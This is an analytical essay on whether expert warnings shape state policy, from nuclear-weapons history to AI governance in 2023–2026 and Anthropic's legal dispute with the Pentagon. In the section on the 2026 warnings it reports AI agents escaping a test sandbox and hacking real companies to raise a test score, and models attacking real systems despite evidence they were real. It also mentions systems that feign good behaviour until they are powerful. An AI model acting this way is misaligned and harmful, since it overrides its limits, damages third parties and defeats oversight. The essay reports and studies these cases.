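In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York judged the committee's advice basically correct. He argued elsewhere that the United States could have waited until the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb and still had time to match it. Bundy accepted this as a technical matter but thought no president could have survived the political damage. Nobody knows whether Stalin would have agreed to a ban, because neither government raised the question with the other. The case is strong evidence that scientists can't persuade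 a state to hold back alone, but it doesn't show whether they could have persuaded both states to do so together.

### Fallout, missile defence and epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas offered a theory of when experts change policy. In *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), he defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Haas argued that leaders turn to these experts when they are uncertain about a technical problem. The experts then help define the state's interests, and their influence lasts if they win posts inside government.

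By this definition, the scientists of 1945 and 1949 were barely a community, since they disagreed about both the facts and the goal. Those who studied radioactive fallout came closer to being one. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated inhabited Pacific islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. In 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. That year, researchers and volunteers in St Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a product of nuclear tests that the body stores like calcium. They found that levels had risen during the 1950s.

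Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, published estimates of the deaths that fallout would cause. By his own account, in 1962 he urged the minister responsible for nuclear weapons to propose a test ban that exempted underground tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took that form, prohibiting tests in the air, in space and under water.

The research helps explain why atmospheric tests became so unpopular, but there were other reasons for the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments a year earlier, and both had just completed large series of tests. Each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from abroad, but they could not agree on inspections for underground ones. Scientists helped end the two states' atmospheric testing but did not stop weapons development, which continued with underground tests. The United States conducted more tests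 after the treaty than before it.

Sakharov's influence also had limits. According to sakharov.space, a site about his life, the Soviet authorities declared him politically unreliable in 1968 and removed him from classified work. The United States had withdrawn Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) applies Haas's idea to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Adler traces the treaty to American strategists and scientists who argued in the 1950s that enemies could share an interest in making war less likely. They reasoned that missile defences were dangerous because the other side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Some of them brought these ideas into American policy by joining or advising the Kennedy administration. The ideas also spread to the Soviet Union, partly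 through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs had met privately since 1957. Soviet participants needed official approval to attend, which made them less independent but gave them a way to report to their leaders.

In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument against missile defences in a meeting with President Johnson and insisted that defence was moral. Five years later his government signed a treaty that limited each country to two small missile-defence sites and relied on satellites to check compliance. The best evidence for Adler's argument is that Soviet leaders came to accept an idea they had dismissed.

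Still, missile defences were expensive and easy to overwhelm, and Soviet leaders worried that American technology would pull ahead. In 1969 the US Senate came within one vote of blocking the American system. The scientists were telling both governments that a costly weapon didn't work very well, and governments accept that more easily than advice to give up a weapon that works. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, when its government wanted missile defences again.

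### The realist reply

Realists think scientists get too much credit in such cases, because states give up only the weapons they do not need. The strategist Colin Gray made a related argument in *House of Cards* (1992). He wrote that countries want arms control most when they might fight each other, but then they trust each other too little to achieve it, so agreements are easy only between states that hardly need them.

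The ban on blinding lasers fits the realist view well. Around 1990 the International Committee of the Red Cross brought together eye specialists, lawyers and military experts to study lasers that could blind soldiers. The United States, which had been developing such weapons, changed its policy in 1995, and a United Nations conference banned them that October, before any army had used them widely. But the ban covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept the lasers they valued for measuring distances and guiding bombs.

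The history of biological weapons is harder for realists to explain. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had campaigned against these weapons for years and knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger personally. Officials also had military reasons for ending the programme. Germs might spread to friendly troops and their effects depended on the weather, the United States already had nuclear weapons as a deterrent, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help poorer countries. A realist would say that Meselson was advising the government to give up weapons it did not need.

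The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme to tens of thousands of employees. By the American reasoning, its large nuclear arsenal made biological weapons as unnecessary for it as for the United States. But Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biologist, had told his government that the new molecular biology could produce better weapons. The two superpowers were in similar positions but reached opposite conclusions, each encouraged by its own scientists. A weapon's military value is partly a matter of judgement, and experts can influence that judgement in either direction.

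The convention had no inspections, and friendly contact between scientists did not make up for the lack of them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson found their story plausible until he investigated in Russia in the 1990s and helped disprove it.

None of these cases shows scientists persuading a state to give up a weapon that it still considered very valuable. The realists are right about that, but they treat a state's needs as fixed, even though Kosygin's government changed its mind about missile defence within five years.

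### Which conditions hold for AI

Five conditions recur in the cases where scientists had some success, though no case has all of them in full.

| Case | Timing | Access to leaders | Military value | Counterparts in the rival state | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Use of the atomic bomb, 1945** | After officials had recommended use | Blocked | High | None in contact | Only with inspectors |
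| **Hydrogen bomb, 1949** | Before the decision | Good, but in secret | High | None in contact | Possible for tests |
| **Test ban, 1963** | After years of testing | Good | Moderate, since tests could move underground | Active | Good above ground |
| **Missile defence, 1972** | Before large deployments | Good | Doubtful | Active | Good |
| **Biological weapons, 1972** | After both sides had them | Good in the US | Low to the US, high to the USSR | Some promoted the weapons | None |
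| **Blinding lasers, 1995** | Before wide use | Good | Low | Several countries' experts took part | None |

In the two cases where warnings clearly failed, the weapons had high military value and the scientists had no contact with counterparts in the rival state. Verification mattered less for lasers because nobody had much reason to cheat.

**Timing** still favours warnings to governments about AI, because there is no public sign that the United States or China has begun its own project to build superintelligence, though that could change quickly. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush urged the Secretary of State to delay the first hydrogen bomb test while a ban was still possible. According to Bundy in The New York Review of Books, the programme already had too much technical and political momentum to stop. Private AI development has similar momentum now, so a warning is more likely to shape a state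 project than to prevent the technology.

**Access** is fairly good while the work stays in companies, whose researchers can resign, publish or talk to legislators. A secret project would remove much of that access. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to preserve some of it. Technical staff could raise safety concerns through a surrogate who would protect their anonymity, and the process would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it. Congress would also give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject the training of new models. These measures would address the problem Szilárd faced, since his petition depended on the goodwill of the general it might embarrass. They would do less for a group like Oppenheimer's committee, which reached the president but had its advice rejected. A board with a veto might have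 prevented that, but a government in a race has little reason to create one.

AI clearly fails the condition of **low military value**, though officials would value it less if they believed alignment researchers' warning that a superintelligence might not obey the state that built it. Nixon's advisers similarly put little value on germs that might infect their own side. When Franck and Oppenheimer asked their government to forgo nuclear bombs, they had no such warning to give, because they expected the bombs to work. The Manhattan Project's scientists could calculate that a bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but no calculation can yet settle whether people could control a superintelligence, so officials who want to proceed can always find an expert to reassure them.

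That makes agreement among experts more important than it was for fallout. AI researchers do not form an epistemic community in Haas's full sense. Many worry about losing control of AI, but they disagree about how likely that is and whether to stop, slow down or win the race to build it. A government can choose which researchers to listen to, as Stimson's advisers could choose between the Franck Report and the Scientific Panel.

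Western alignment researchers have counterparts in China, and Chinese and Western researchers have signed joint statements about AI risk. They may find it easier to meet than Soviet and American scientists did in the 1950s. The outcome depends on what the Chinese researchers advise and whether their leaders listen. A researcher who tells Chinese leaders that superintelligence is within reach could prompt them to pursue it, much as Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders to pursue biological weapons based on genetic engineering.

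**Verification** is only partly possible. Satellites can find a large data centre, as they could find a missile defence site, but they can't show what its computers are doing. Fermi and Rabi's proposal relied on other countries noticing a test, because nobody could be sure of having a hydrogen bomb without setting one off. A developer can train and test a dangerous AI model without producing any signal a foreign government could detect from a distance.

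## How warnings about AI have changed government policy

Few officials think AI has little military value, so warnings about it lack a condition that helped several of the earlier scientists. Governments have responded anyway since 2023, with anything from a dismissive remark to a law. Five steps, in rising order of commitment, allow a comparison:

1. **Attention:** officials discuss the warning, if only to reject it.
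2. **Official statements:** a government declares that the danger is real, or promises to act.
3. **New institutions:** a government gives people the job of studying or managing the danger.
4. **Binding rules:** a law or order creates duties that the government can enforce.
5. **Changed military practice:** armed forces build, buy, test or use AI differently because of the danger.

A government can skip steps, and it may have had other reasons for what it did. A warning probably influenced a measure if the dates fit, the measure deals with loss of control, and no other explanation is as good. The two versions of premise 4 predict different patterns. If warnings are futile, they should lead to attention and statements but nothing further. If they are perverse, they should lead to measures that speed up development.

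### The 2023 statement and the safety institutes

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no policy proposals, which made it easy to sign and easy for governments to agree with.

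Britain responded fastest. Eight days later its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety, held that November at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, declared there that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, intentional or not, and named problems of control and alignment among the causes. Diplomats had paid little attention to this subject a year earlier, so the researchers' warnings probably did much to bring about the declaration.

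Warnings about AI played a smaller part than it looks in creating Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. The institute grew out of a taskforce that was also meant to help British industry. Sunak's government had announced £100 million for the taskforce in April 2023, five weeks before the extinction statement. But the government then chose an investor, Ian Hogarth, to lead it. He had just published an essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". In Peter Haas's theory, experts' influence lasts when they win posts like this one.

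In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 reached the fourth step because it required developers to report their safety tests. The alignment community can claim only part of the credit for that too. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Biden's administration also founded an American AI Safety Institute.

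Much of this did not last. Biden's order had got further up the scale than either institute, but President Trump revoked it after 15 months. At the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration, and Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities instead of its safety. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute still studies loss of control, and Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI in 2027. The American centre turned towards national security and the competitiveness of American AI.

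Ben Landau-Taylor predicts that persuading a government of the danger will produce a military programme. Britain's response suggests that belief in the danger is not enough to start one. British officials took the warnings seriously and set up a body to test other people's models, but there is no public sign that they started a military project to build AGI. Britain has far fewer chips than the United States and no realistic chance of building AGI first, so a persuaded American government might act differently.

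Legislatures have made more durable rules. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission had drafted the act before ChatGPT existed. Several members of the European Parliament who were negotiating it later promised rules for very powerful AI, citing a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

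The link between warnings and policy is closer in California. Since January 2026, a state law has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, and to report serious incidents. The law is a milder successor to the 2024 bill that the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored, Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against, and the governor vetoed. A warning therefore led to a binding rule within three years, and many of the same people were involved in both.

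### The warnings of 2026

By 2026 many of the people giving warnings worked for the frontier labs or ran them. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The company thought AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. That month its chief executive, Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, a very slow character in *The Lord of the Rings*, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Trump had just created the voluntary route for giving officials early access to new models, but Amodei wanted mandatory tests for loss of control, automated AI research, cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous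 AI* (2026).

On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

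Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their targets were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

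A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading labs published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026), and a later count of 1,324 included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

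The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees wanted mechanisms for slowing AI development to be ready for later use, and were not calling for an immediate slowdown. Such mechanisms could give rival states the assurance they need in a trust dilemma, and a request to prepare them is harder to dismiss than a demand to stop. But the mandate Trump announced for his AI task force in October does not mention tools for controlling the pace of development.

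Jacob Coxon's resignation drew far more attention. He had worked on AI at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years when he left Anthropic in early September and wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. The post passed 150 million views within days. Constantin (2026) writes in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain by exaggerating the power of the company's products.

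Several colleagues confirmed his account of what insiders believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also saw a meaningful risk. These are opinions, and people who choose to work on alignment are probably more worried than most of their colleagues. But officials could no longer assume that the people closest to the technology were privately unworried.

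### From "hoax" to task force

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded at a defence conference on 10 September. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that he described a "doom loop" of fears about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity, which had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". He thought the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could reduce any harm. His explanation of why people were afraid does not answer Coxon's claim that developers expect to build systems they may not be able to control.

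When reporters asked Trump the same day whether he had any concerns about extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He worried instead that the United States would be in a very bad position if it did not "win AI", and he said it led China by about a year. In the illustrative game between two states, a leader with so little fear of losing control races whatever the rival does.

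Two days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". By then the summer's warnings had gained the president's attention, but he had rejected them.

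Trump's administration then began to act. On 29 September he signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He also hosted leading technology executives for lunch and announced an accord on developing AI safely. Fortune reports that the accord is voluntary and in effect leaves the companies to police themselves. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

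The new name could make warnings harder to express. The order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, so in federal documents the term covers spam filters as well as systems that could outthink their makers. Officials have no accepted term for superintelligence in the researchers' sense until Congress adopts a new definition, which the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose.

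On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (Gulf News, 2026) names its four leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office; and Michael. They report to the president and his chief of staff. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) says the members also include Vance, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government's responsibility should be. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the deadline for the Pentagon's steering committee on AGI.

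This counts as a new institution, and the warnings probably helped to create it. Trump set it up four weeks after Coxon's post, although he had just called the danger a hoax, and its report must cover risks. However, its main task is to make sure that America "continues to lead the World", which was already his aim. The warnings therefore seem to have added a study of the dangers to a policy of racing. The perversity thesis would require the warnings to have created that policy, but they neither created nor changed it.

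Amodei helped to frame the message that way, telling reporters at the White House that if the companies worked with the president, "we can win safely". One of Landau-Taylor's critics had recommended much the same approach. The approach got Amodei a hearing from an administration whose defence department was still in court with his company. But Clayton said the consensus on national security that day was that American leadership in AI mattered most, so officials seem to have heeded the part about winning more than the part about safety.

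Trump's position softened a little in the following weeks. Reuters reported that in early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". In September he had denied that there was anything to manage. He now accepted that there was, but he ruled out strong binding rules before his own task force had reported.

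### Amodei's plan and the bills in Congress

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress for the rules the president had rejected. Frontier labs would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and give evaluators access similar to that of employees. The government could block risky training. To slow any intelligence explosion, labs would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted some of these measures voluntarily.

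In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential, and that he asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Because of that opening, a legislator who reads only the first page may remember AI's power but not its danger.

The plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). That seems too sweeping, given that rival chief executives had expressed support for the September essay. But Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Amodei had acknowledged in his September essay that Anthropic's support for regulation drew this charge.

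The suspicion is not unreasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. His objection is a reason for public officials to write and enforce the rules, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks wants. The plan's paperwork would burden small companies most, but its compulsory wait before using a much stronger model would restrict the companies that have one, including Anthropic.

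In October, Sacks had made a more specific objection to a bill Anthropic wrote that was circulating in Congress. The bill would treat a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the same figure the European Union uses to identify the most powerful models. Sacks argued that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including start-ups far from the frontier, but accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right that a fixed threshold covers more companies over time, because computing gets cheaper every year, but Congress could solve this by raising the number.

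Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are sponsoring another bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which they negotiated for months. LawAI calls it a comprehensive frontier safety bill and thinks legislation is urgent, because the government has been using powers that weren't designed for frontier AI, without due process for the affected company. The bill would also override state AI laws, a provision for which Obernolte had long struggled to find a Democratic partner. If it replaced California's law with a weaker one, the United States could end up with less binding regulation of loss of control than it has now.

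Neither bill seems to have become law by the end of November, when Amodei was still asking Congress to act. At the federal level, then, the warnings of 2026 have led to an institution and a voluntary accord, but binding rules are still only proposals. Sacks, who opposes Amodei's plan, sits on the task force that will advise the president.

### Whether accidents persuade where arguments fail

Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, had motivated her to support the bill. Her decision suggests that a demonstration can influence a legislator more than a decade of argument can. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne take a similar idea much further, arguing that the public will not support a ban on advanced AI until it has seen serious harm, and that safety work makes accidents rarer and milder. If humanity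 needs a ban to survive, preventing accidents may therefore make extinction more likely. They suggest that it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban on dangerous research. In Hirschman's terms, this is another perversity argument, but it is directed against safety research, which Landau-Taylor defends.

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely in order to win support for a ban that might never come or might turn out to be unnecessary. They also doubt that the strategy would work. Companies can present a small accident as a fixable glitch, while a very large one may come too late. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, so there would be no warning. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also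 have little credibility when they tried to use it to argue for a ban.

The 2026 break-ins were accidents of roughly the size the strategy needs, and they persuaded some people. Altman, a leading advocate of fast development, paused training and began to talk about pacing. Brittney Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei changed his mind because of the OpenAI incident and AI's growing part in building its own successors. He had thought the 2023 call for a pause was premature, because studying the alignment of that era's models was like learning human psychology from bacteria.

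Both men already understood the technology and took the danger seriously. Trump and Michael dismissed it seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's incidents also came with the kind of explanation that Sterri and Skjelbred predicted, because a misconfigured network sounds like something an engineer can fix. Anthropic itself still judged that the models had behaved badly. An accident seems to persuade people who already have a theory that explains it. If so, arguments can make accidents more persuasive, and years of apparently ineffective warnings may have determined who took the July incident seriously.

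The incidents also weaken the claim that safety work suppresses warnings. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test of their hacking ability, and developers run such tests partly to learn whether a model is dangerous. Without the test, the same behaviour might have appeared first in a customer's system, or nobody might have noticed it. Some safety work prevents accidents, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne assume, but some finds problems early and gives people evidence to show officials.

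Governments may take years to change policy after an accident. Nine years passed between the hydrogen bomb test that contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and the treaty that ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests. If Amodei is right about how fast AI is improving, an AI accident in 2026 would have to lead to policy changes much sooner.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rely on unemployment instead. They argue that if AI takes jobs quickly, workers will organise across borders and force governments to ban frontier research. Slow job losses would let governments quiet opposition with small concessions, so in the short run campaigners might support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects. They admit that this strategy is ethically dubious and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power. The Pentagon may also be no more receptive to fears of unemployment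 than to fears of extinction, since Michael put both in the same "doom loop".

The plan to stop AI development through a workers' movement is especially poorly suited to a race between states. One objection to it is that dangerous systems might arrive before mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that AI companies must keep releasing profitable products to attract investment, so the public will feel the effects in time. But a state could fund its project with taxes and release no products. China also bans independent trade unions, so a workers' movement could stop development in the United States without affecting it in China.

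### Whether any measure binds the military

The last column of this table shows how little of the policy described so far reaches the armed forces.

| Measure | Highest step | Part played by warnings | Effect on armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley declaration, 2023** | Official statement | Large | None |
| **British safety institute, 2023** | New institution | Moderate | No authority over them |
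| **Biden's executive order, 2023** | Binding rule, revoked in 2025 | Moderate | Led to separate rules for national security |
| **EU AI Act, 2024** | Binding rule | Moderate | Exempts military uses |
| **California's law, 2025** | Binding rule | Large | Applies to developers only |
| **White House accord, 2026** | Official statement | Moderate | Voluntary promises by companies |
| **Super Intelligence Force, 2026** | New institution | Moderate | Pentagon helps to lead it |

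The EU's AI Act explicitly exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore train a model without meeting the safety duties that would apply if a company sold the same model to the public. Legislators included the exemption because member states control their own defence, but it covers the actors that critics of the alignment community expect to matter most.

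Biden's rules for national security agencies came closest to the fifth step. In October 2024 his administration issued a framework that forbade them to remove humans from the president's process for deciding to use nuclear weapons, and required them to assess the risks of other high-impact uses. The framework formally bound the military, but any later president can withdraw it, and it governed how agencies use AI more than how anyone trains it. Pete Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can also waive any requirement that is not in statute. A lasting restriction on the American military would therefore have to come from Congress.

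Congress has made one small start with the Pentagon's steering committee on AGI, but the statute does not require the department to adopt the guardrails the committee proposes. Military officers also have their own reasons to want weapons they can control. In 2012, long before the extinction statement, the Pentagon adopted a directive requiring that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. If officials adopt the committee's guardrails, they may do so as much out of concern about malfunctioning weapons as about superintelligence.

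In 2026 concern about safety has visibly changed military practice in only one way, which the alignment community did not want. After Anthropic insisted on extra safeguards for military uses of its models, the Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Michael told reporters that about 90% of it had moved by September.

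## Whether AI companies can set terms for military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most direct test so far of whether a private developer can hold a military customer to its terms. Anthropic refused to drop two conditions on how the Pentagon could use its models, and it lost the Pentagon as a customer. Two courts then disagreed about how far the government could go in response to the refusal.

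### Two limits and a demand to drop them

Anthropic was willing to supply the military. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

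Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model it had already delivered. Even while both sides accepted the terms, Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon to follow them.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI models. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses", the standard that Pete Hegseth's January memorandum later extended to all AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On weapons, he said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could be so grave. Better models could resolve the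 objection about weapons, but not the one about surveillance.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the argument was mainly about who would decide. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the department called in real time to ask. A commander in the middle of an operation would have good reason to object to making that call. Michael was also alarmed when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, because he thought it meant the company might disable its software. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

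On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous for the department to use and too important for it to lose.

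Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The negotiations continued despite this. On 2 March Michael wrote a memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, but two days later he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and told him "we are very close here".

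### What the two designations do

Hegseth relied on Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, both of which Congress wrote to keep dangerous suppliers out of government computer systems.

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the risk** | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
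| **Effect on Anthropic** | Bars it from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Keeps Claude out of the department's information systems, including through contractors |
| **Where Anthropic could challenge it** | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| **Status in late November 2026** | A judge has set it aside | In force, with a request for a rehearing pending |

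Neither designation is as broad as the announcements of 27 February. Section 3252 does not apply to other agencies, and it does not let the Pentagon forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Under that law, a company that sells boots to the army could still use Claude for its own bookkeeping. According to Lawfare, a government-wide ban under the 2018 act would also need orders from the secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence, issued after notifying Anthropic.

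### Two courts

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the Section 3252 designation in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", and that this was unlawful retaliation for speech. She also found that they should have given the company a hearing first, and that the company did not meet Section 3252's definition of a risk.

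But Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. Her ruling protected Anthropic from penalties beyond losing the Pentagon's business, but gave it no right to make the Pentagon accept its terms.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, because it considered judicial interference with military technology during a conflict worse than financial harm to one company. The judges were divided at the May hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government".

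On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic's good intentions did not matter because the 2018 act concerns what a supplier does to its product, whatever the motive. Anthropic could not interfere with a model that the military was already running, but it would shape each new version through training, and the department could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation because, in its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for campaigning for AI regulation.

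Henderson argued in dissent that the law covers deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar objection. CCIA has an interest in the outcome, but the worry seems justified. Every AI developer shapes its models through training, so under the majority's reading a Secretary could probably find a risk in any developer that refused a contract term.

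Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252's narrower definition. They are harder to reconcile on the facts, since Lin thought the government was punishing criticism and the majority thought the government was responding to a failed negotiation.

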